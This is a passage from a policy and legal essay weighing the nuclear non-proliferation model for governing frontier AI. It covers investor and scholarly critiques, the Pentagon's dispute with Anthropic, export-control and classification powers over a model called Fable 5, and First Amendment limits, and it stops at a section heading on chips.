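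Some parts depend on others, though. Belfield's inspectors would have little leverage over a country that could get its chips elsewhere, and export controls on model weights achieve little if a foreign intelligence service can steal them. Testing for nuclear knowledge depends least on the other parts, but only because the government has spent eighty years keeping the secrets that the testers look for. Nothing comparable exists for hacking, where private companies hold much of the expertise and a good deal of it is already public.

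## The case against the nuclear model

Many critics of the nuclear model still want the government to act on AI. Investors and advocates of open development would mostly leave developers alone and punish people who misuse the technology. Security scholars accept more regulation but think nuclear weapons are a bad guide to it.

### The investors' argument

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has campaigned against controls on AI development since at least 2024, when its founders say an official talked of classifying AI. The firm has money at stake. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission to the federal government, describes it as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers. Two of its partners discuss the nuclear comparison in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), which asks why people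 wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk.

The firm claims that AI is mathematics and code, much of it already public, and that governments should regulate what people do with it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Similarly, lawmakers didn't burden the technical rules that let computers exchange data, but held people responsible for what they did on the internet.

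This argument works for linear algebra, published training methods and open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but not for the weights of a closed model. Those weights are only numbers, but they can be kept secret, like the combination of a safe. Governments also regulate how companies make some products, such as explosives and medicines, because punishing someone after the harm is done would be too late.

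The firm also argues that regulation would leave the field to a few large companies. Perault points out that a start-up can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated rule, as large companies can. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the firm's co-founder discusses what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate AI. The argument has some support from events in 2026, when the White House showed its unpublished framework mainly to large companies.

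But frontier training is so expensive that few companies can afford it anyway, and a law can spare small developers the cost of compliance by exempting them, as the ATOMIC Act would. An exemption doesn't address the fear that the government will direct companies, however, because officials who deal with only three or four companies can get a lot from them just by asking.

The investors' third argument is that the United States leads by being open. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that open Chinese models accounted for up to 30 per cent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 700 million times from Hugging Face by January 2026.

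The first of these figures leaves out developers who build on closed models, and the second is a peak value from a study by a16z itself and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. The figures still show that a foreign customer whom Washington cuts off has a free Chinese alternative. People outside venture capital make a similar case. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that people around the world will adopt the best models regardless of origin, so good American open models would spread widely. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, describes the United States as betting on control and China on diffusion.

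It is less clear that government secrecy caused the American shortfall. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) accuses the Biden administration of playing "Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took over open source. But that administration chose not to restrict open-weight models. American companies sell access to their best models, which gave them a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

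The same page calls secrecy a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Nationality is poor evidence of who leaks, but Aschenbrenner agrees that the laboratories leak and concludes that the government should tighten security. The two sides disagree about whether security can improve enough to be worthwhile.

### What the investors would do instead

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* starts with existing law. Someone who commits fraud with AI has still committed fraud, and a company whose AI tool discriminates in hiring should answer under civil rights law. The firm wants Congress to fill any gaps and give enforcement agencies the money and technical staff to bring cases.

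It would also require developers of powerful models to publish "AI model facts", like a nutrition label, listing who built the model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and licence terms. The list doesn't include safety test results. Separately, the firm suggests that a federal office test models for skills such as helping with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or evading human control.

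Other companies want similarly narrow rules. An open letter supporting open-weight AI, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but asks for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

Liability works well for harms like fraud, with a victim, a culprit and a loss that a court can measure. It works less well if someone abroad uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. Prosecutors may never reach the attacker. The hospital could sue the developer, but it would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model, and a16z wants judges to take account of a defendant's good-faith safeguards. If the disaster were large enough, no company could pay the damages.

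### The security scholars' argument

The best-known scholarly case against the model is "Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance", by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. AI Frontiers published it in June 2025.

Horowitz and Kahn first argue that AI has much wider uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it are hard to separate from debates about nuclear weapons. AI has uses in almost every sector. The two expect the most common uses to be commercial, or military tasks such as helping officers make decisions, and they insist that AI is not itself a weapon. Rules designed for weapons would therefore apply mostly to people who aren't making weapons.

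Some critics of the nuclear model accept that an AI model might help an unskilled person build a weapon of mass destruction, but say it is still uncertain whether the risk is real. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to get such weapons, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. This comparison seems too quick, because a doctorate takes years, while an AI model could give the same help to anyone with an account. Deemed-export rules also limit what an American laboratory may show a foreign physicist.

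Critics of the nuclear model also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree. A country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like the combustion engine, because how well it performs matters more than merely having it. A policy designed to stop countries from crossing a threshold is therefore hard to apply to AI, which doesn't have one.

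Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence might give its builder a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy rests largely on that possibility. Someone who shares his forecast could accept everything Horowitz and Kahn say about present-day AI and still disagree with them about policy.

If a better model is worth more, a six-month lead also has value. Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls can give a government more time, and say the question is then how it uses that time. This allows for temporary controls, but not for restricting the technology permanently.

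They would update the institutions that already govern the areas where people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Their examples of good models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is a surprising choice, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, which is stricter than anything the government has required of AI models in general. They object to non-proliferation as a model, and someone could accept that objection and still want licensing.

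### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make people less safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they count export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights as forms of non-proliferation. Knowledge of how to build these models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the same control.

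If frontier models were restricted, many products would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights of a restricted model leaked, a country that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Across this essay and a sequel in 2026, their proposals include:

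- using AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and paying outsiders who report flaws
- screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences
- requiring developers to be open about high-stakes systems and to report harmful incidents, with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
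- promoting competition, including through open model releases

Most of these proposals would help however AI develops. A laboratory that refuses a suspicious order stops a terrorist whether the recipe came from a textbook or a chatbot. The last proposal is riskier because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

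The sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers are unpredictable enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did all three, since officials feared attacks that nobody had yet carried out with the models, ordinary customers lost access, and Lutnick acted without a public rule.

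Critics of the nuclear model also point to earlier scares. In the 1990s the government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

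The older tools, however, found flaws for people to exploit, whereas in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face themselves. A rural hospital may not be able to secure its computers in the few months before open models catch up with the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such organizations are at real risk and that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

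They also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the federal government is not good at, while the President can act alone to restrict a company. This explains why governments have neglected resilience, but it also gives reason to doubt that they will build it in time.

### Turning security powers on a company

Critics also worry about who would use these powers, and against whom. In Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the engineer Stephen Pimentel objects that the tests and thresholds under Trump's June order are classified. He grants that the cyber threat is real, but asks how much technical judgement a republic should hand to its security agencies. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer warns that one-off actions like the letter to Anthropic can add up to a rule before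 anyone sets out to write one.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave critics of the nuclear model an example. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted to use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk to national security and that military contractors could do no business with it (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

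The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the one made under a law that applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

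On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage. She also thought contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

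The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws have different definitions. The judges did disagree about motive. Lin saw punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Any customer may turn down a product that doesn't meet its needs. Hegseth went much further in his February announcement by telling other companies whom they could trade with.

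Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider the ruling. They said it would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also noted that Hegseth announced his decision four days before making the formal determination. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

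The designation is a procurement power, unlike classification or an export control, and Anthropic could fight it in open court. The financial damage also seems limited, since the company's annualised revenue grew from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. But the June export controls applied to Anthropic while it was suing the government. Amazon's report of a jailbreak triggered those controls, which may have had nothing to do with the dispute. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two were connected, and secret criteria make it harder. The same worry arose in October, when Emil Michael, who had celebrated the September ruling, threatened export controls.

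### A dangerous capability in a general product

Supporters of control can accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and still argue that a particular capability may need strict control. Nuclear law worked somewhat like this, since it kept weapon design secret but left much of nuclear physics open. Showing that AI as a whole isn't a weapon doesn't settle whether everyone should have access to a model's full hacking ability.

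The opponents concede much of this. Andreessen Horowitz wants federal tests for dangerous capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short-term limits on access may help. They say less about what should happen when a test finds a dangerous capability. Andreessen Horowitz says only that the response should follow the evidence.

The firm also maintains that AI adds no new net risk in computer security because it helps both attackers and defenders. Yet in the same document, the firm predicts that AI could let many more groups carry out attacks that only the most sophisticated can manage today. Both claims can be true only if defenders everywhere improve as fast as the number of attackers grows.

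How narrowly a government can control a capability depends on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic could restrict hacking in Fable 5 and leave most other uses alone because it kept the weights. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can't reliably restrict particular uses after that, because users can strip out the safeguards.

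A control aimed only at dangerous capabilities would restrict open-weight releases most, and those are what the investors most want to protect. Careful drafting cannot remove this conflict between the investors and the supporters of control.

Even so, the reply justifies much narrower controls than those in the nuclear model. To restrict one capability, the government would need a test, a threshold, and a rule for lifting the restriction once freely available tools can do the same thing. It wouldn't need to classify AI research or require security clearances for researchers. If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, the restriction would be useful for about that long, and its value would depend on how many hospitals and power companies fixed their systems in that time.

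## Whether the executive has the legal power

In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a single broad power over atomic energy. For AI, the executive has to rely on several older powers, which Congress and past presidents created to deal with government secrets, bomb designs, patents, factories and exports. Each covers part of what an official might want to do about a frontier model, and courts have tested almost none of them on AI.

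### Classification by executive order

An official who wanted to mark a training method "Secret" would turn first to Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, which sets the rules for ordinary classification. The subject must be one the order lists, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced.

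AI would easily meet the subject requirement, because the order's list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Ownership is the obstacle, because if a company trains a model with its investors' money, the government neither owns the weights nor ordered their production. The remaining basis is control, which the order defines as the originating agency's authority "to regulate access to the information".

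A government lawyer would seem to have a weak argument that the Commerce Department controlled Fable 5 because it regulated access in June 2026. The definition of control refers to the agency that originated the information, and the department did not originate any. If an export restriction amounted to control, officials could classify the drawings of any machine tool that needs an export licence.

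The government could classify a laboratory's work much more simply through a contract. If the Pentagon pays a laboratory to train a model for secret work, the laboratory is producing information for the government. The same is true of research under a grant whose terms allow classification. Officials can also share existing secrets with a company, such as the questions in the classified cyber test, and anything the company writes that reveals those secrets is classified too.

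The voluntary arrangements of 2026 could therefore matter more than they appear to. If officials try a model for 30 days, their own report on it would be government information, though the trial doesn't make the model's weights government information. Anthropic has also promised to work on the government's research priorities, and the results might count as produced for the government, depending on terms that neither side has published.

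The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". This protection is limited because officials decide what is clearly related. They probably couldn't classify a theorem about why neural networks learn, but they probably could classify a method that makes models much better at finding software flaws, if the government had some claim to it.

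The President could delete the ownership requirement without asking Congress. But classification mainly binds people who have agreed to keep information secret. Government employees and contractors sign secrecy agreements, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer. A researcher who never signed one owes no such duty. Prosecutors could try the Espionage Act, which covers national defence information no matter who holds it, but in 1945 an appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had used public sources to compile reports on American aviation for Germany.

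### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act avoids the ownership problem, but it covers only nuclear subjects. Officials can't use it to classify a method for training general-purpose models, however dangerous they think the method is.

The government might be able to use the Atomic Energy Act against a model's outputs. As Zhang and Henderson explain, if the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that a model was giving away weapon designs, either could subpoena the developer and examine what the model writes. The Attorney General could then seek an injunction against anyone who "is about to" break the law.

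The view that using public sources is no defence draws on the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, in which the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. A capable model could combine ideas in the same way much faster.

A criminal case would also depend on whether the developer intended harm or had reason to believe it would follow. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the 1979 case more or less inferred the reason to believe from the danger of the information. They suggest that a company's own warnings could count against it, and quote Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real nuclear and similar risks. If they are right, the law gives companies a reason to say less about what their tests find, when a regulator would want them to say more. But the 1979 case was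 about an injunction, and a criminal jury would probably demand better evidence of what the defendant knew.

Model weights are even harder to classify than outputs. Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be Restricted Data, but developers can't neatly separate those from the rest, so a court would probably have to treat the whole file as secret or none of it. No court has ruled on outputs or weights.

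The Act may limit the states more than it limits AI companies. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers liable for mass deaths caused with a nuclear weapon their model helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think federal law may already leave no room for state rules on nuclear information.

### Patents, factories and emergencies

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can ask the patent commissioner to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent, even if the inventor is a private person who never took government money. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it within months after protests. But officials can only act on inventions in patent applications, so they cannot use the Act on training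 methods that a laboratory keeps as trade secrets, or on model weights, which nobody patents.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' and collect information from industry. The Biden administration used the information power to require reports on large training runs. An administration could probably use the Act to get computing time or access to an existing model. It is less clear that officials could make a company build a different model, for instance one that no longer refuses certain military tasks. They could not use the Act to classify research.

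The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable points out that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Two federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. IEEPA therefore looks suitable for cutting off named Chinese or Russian organisations, but a poor basis for keeping a model from every foreigner.

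### The two grounds of the June letter

Export law is the only one of these powers the government has used to take a frontier model off the market. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited two legal provisions but, according to Bloomberg, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind most controls on dual-use goods. Congress wanted the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and then control their export. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

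However, the Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the same section, which sets out an interagency process with an opportunity for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Emerging Technology Division, which does this work for the Commerce Department, assesses among other things whether foreigners can already get the technology elsewhere. Anthropic's claim that a Chinese model could find the same software flaws would have complicated that assessment in June.

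In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process before naming the models and, if he hadn't, what entitled him to skip it. The department asked for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, and it might argue that this was enough. But it seems hard to convince a court that a general request for comments covers two particular products eight years later.

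Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the department's detailed rules. Under it, officials may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military intelligence work in certain countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, these countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as those on two further lists, such as Iran and Cuba. The department created these controls with its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

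A model that can break into computers is of interest to Chinese military intelligence. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accept that the risk has a factual basis in the public record, but they call it unprecedented to use that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has normally used is-informed letters for cases such as sales of chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

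The government's best answer is that a rule confined to China might be easy to evade, because a spy can open an account in Canada or borrow someone else's. Lutnick's letter of 26 June is consistent with this argument, since Axios reports that the department had by then evaluated the models' "diversion risks". But nearly anything sold online could reach a spy through a third country. If the risk of diversion is enough to justify a wider rule, the regulation's list of countries barely limits the government's power.

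### Weights, outputs and access

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, dangerous outputs and access to the running model. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, but how plausible depends on which of the three the government is controlling.

The weights fit export law best. A copy of the weights is the technology itself, and sending one to a server in Shanghai is an export by any ordinary meaning. Controlling them may not require a new rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added weights to the control list, and while the Harvard Law Review essay treats that rule as rescinded, Reddie describes the entry for weights as merely unenforced. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have affected the company's foreign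 employees and left Fable 5 on sale worldwide.

A cleverer theory is that the controls apply to the models' outputs. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and they already cover certain tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes working instructions for such a tool, its answer might be controlled technology. But Lutnick didn't make this argument in the letter. He imposed the requirement on the two models by name and, as Mayer Brown's lawyers note on Mondaq, did not identify any item that the models were necessary for.

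The remaining issue is access, which is what the letter cut off. The Commerce Department has long held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology.

The department set this out in three advisory opinions replying to companies' questions. In 2009 it treated the sale of computing power over the internet as a service outside the rules. In 2011 it said that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign staff who maintained their systems. In 2014 it dealt with software that customers use in the cloud without downloading. Mayer Brown says that companies across the industry have relied on the opinions and that the opinions were still on the department's website in 2026.

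The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. The department must show a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The definition also leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States isn't a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

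The government could argue that a Chinese laboratory with access to Fable 5 can extract much of what makes it valuable through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic has complained about this. The policy argument is good, but object code carries a similar risk, and the department chose to leave it out.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to close the gap. The bill would amend the 2018 statute to let the department regulate remote access to items that its rules cover. It was mainly a response to Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the idea applies to models too. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that the department lacks the power now. A pending bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes spell out a power to settle whether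 it already exists. Even if the bill became law, the department would still have to show that the model itself is an item under its rules.

If a case reached judgment, the government would probably do better on facts than on law. Judges tend to accept officials' assessments of danger, as the appeals court in Washington did in September when it upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic. But since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. Mark and Scher also expect the major questions doctrine to be an obstacle, because under it courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency does something of great economic or political importance.

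A narrower control would be easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests the department could define the worrying capabilities and add them to 0Y521, its holding category for new items. Every developer could then check whether the definition covered its model. The department used this category in January 2020 for some AI software that analyses geospatial imagery.

### Published models

Export rules generally don't cover technology or software that anyone can get without restriction, such as the technical information in a textbook. A company that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download has published them, so an American who later emails a copy to Brazil doesn't need a licence.

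The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception for Fable 5 because so many people had it. That seems doubtful, since many people had accounts but nobody outside the company was free to copy the model. Similarly, a website can have many users without publishing the program that runs it.

Oddly, the exception means that a developer who sells closely monitored access may face an export control, while one who gives the weights to everybody doesn't. Reddie notes that the reason is practical, since nobody can contain a published file. Officials could try to act before the release by sending an is-informed letter. The government would then be ordering an American company not to publish something, which raises a question about free speech as well as exports.

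### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, came closest to getting an answer. It used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June 2026 it sued the government in federal court in Washington. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, the company asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order to stop enforcement in the meantime.

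Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and also cited IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials, which Congress had barred the executive from restricting. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was worried about precedent. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company", he asked reporters, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

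The case would have been hard to win even if Legion was right about the meaning of "export". ECRA exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but judges set a high bar for such claims. Legion was also only a customer of Anthropic, which received the letter but did not join the suit.

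Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion dropped its claims within days, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on whether selling access to a model is an export, so the department can again claim that it is.

### Free speech and the hydrogen bomb

New legislation could fill many of these gaps, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which block speech or publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

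The government has met that test once for Restricted Data, in *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance, worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews, tours of nuclear plants and public documents. *The Progressive* sent a draft of his article to the Energy Department for comment, and the department went to court to block publication.

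Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. Government lawyers had argued that publication would raise the risk of more countries getting a bomb, or getting one sooner, though they hadn't claimed it would give anyone a bomb immediately. Warren thought that risk was enough, because a wrong decision against the government might lead to nuclear war. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

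The case settled little, because the trial judge's order was temporary and no appeals court decided whether he was right. Other judges don't have to follow him. The lawsuit may also have done harm, since scientists complained at the time that the government's court papers had in effect confirmed Morland's design.

*The Progressive* is probably the government's best precedent for AI, but it isn't a very good one. Warren was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone had seen. In 2025 Mark and Scher considered the lack of any comparable demonstration a serious weakness in a case about AI research. The government could now point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but that wouldn't show that publishing a particular paper on training methods would surely cause irreparable damage. A court seems more likely to stop the release of a working attack on the electricity grid.

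### Computer code as speech

The closest cases to AI come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, even as an academic paper with the code attached. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel held, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

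The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein never got a final ruling. Although his case is famous for establishing that code is speech, it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It said judges should also consider what the code does when run, and it sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed. The opinion still stands, unlike the Bernstein panel's.

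Since then, courts have usually allowed restrictions aimed at what software does. They review these less strictly than restrictions aimed at a message, asking only whether the rule serves an important purpose without limiting much more speech than necessary. In 2008, for example, an engineer accused of exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code was speech, and the judge refused to dismiss the charges.

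### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but probably doesn't protect weights. People write algorithms, read them and argue about them, but they don't read billions of numbers to learn each other's ideas. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which the judges in Bernstein's case did not protect, and describe both as instructions to a machine.

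This seems right for a company that ships a finished model as a product. It is less convincing for a university group that releases weights so that others can study how the model works, because the release is part of a scientific exchange, much as Snuffle was. A court might well treat identical weights differently depending on who released them and why, which would make it hard to write one rule for all open-weight models.

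A model's answers raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad by mail without having to make a special request. An American user could argue by analogy for a right to receive a model's answers, even if the model has no right to speak. The June letter did not formally restrict Americans' access, so a user who lost Fable 5 would also have to persuade a judge that the government was responsible for Anthropic's decision to switch it off for everyone.

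None of this rules out licensing. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as negotiation, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the government could defend limits on dangerous open-weight releases in a similar way. But where a licence affects speech, courts have asked for clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a requirement that officials justify any refusal. The 12 June letter met none of these conditions. It applied until further notice and didn't state what Anthropic had to do to get a licence.

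Officials have repeatedly avoided a final ruling by dropping or changing a restriction while a case was under way, as they did in the Morland, Bernstein and Legion cases. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, government lawyers argued that the challenge was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files' export. Officials need not be acting in bad faith, since the reason for a restriction often disappears. But a company whose product the government has switched off can't count on a court to decide whether that was legal.

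### What each power allows

The entries below cover whether the executive has authority to act. A law that grants this authority could still violate the First Amendment, especially if it stops someone from publishing research.

| What the government might do | Power | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify its own tests of a model, or work a company does for it | Executive Order 13526 | Fits now |
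| Classify a company's independent research or weights | Executive Order 13526 | Needs Congress |
| Stop a model from giving out nuclear weapon designs | Atomic Energy Act | Arguable, with a fairly strong case |
| Treat open weights that contain such designs as Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | Arguable |
| Keep an AI invention in a patent application secret | Invention Secrecy Act | Fits now |
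| Put government orders first, or collect information from developers | Defense Production Act | Fits now |
| Cut off named foreign organisations from a model | IEEPA | Arguable |
| Require a licence to send closed weights abroad | Export law | Fits now |
| Require a licence for foreigners to use a model through an API | Export law | Arguable, with a weak case unless Congress extends the law to remote access |
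| Stop a planned release of open weights | Export law | Arguable |
| Control open weights that are already public | Export law | Needs Congress |
| Make AI research secret from the moment of creation | None | Needs Congress |

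## Whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material

A new statute could give officials the powers they lack, but it couldn't make AI as easy to control as a nuclear weapon. A spy who carried every drawing out of Los Alamos would still have needed an industrial plant to make the plutonium. If AI depends on a comparable ingredient, governments could control that ingredient and leave most research and commerce alone.

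Compute is the usual candidate for an AI equivalent of fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares chips and data centres to uranium and enrichment plants. All of these require a great deal of capital and can serve harmless or harmful ends. Inspectors can also measure the quality of uranium by its level of enrichment and the quality of chips by how many operations they perform per watt.

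### Chips as uranium

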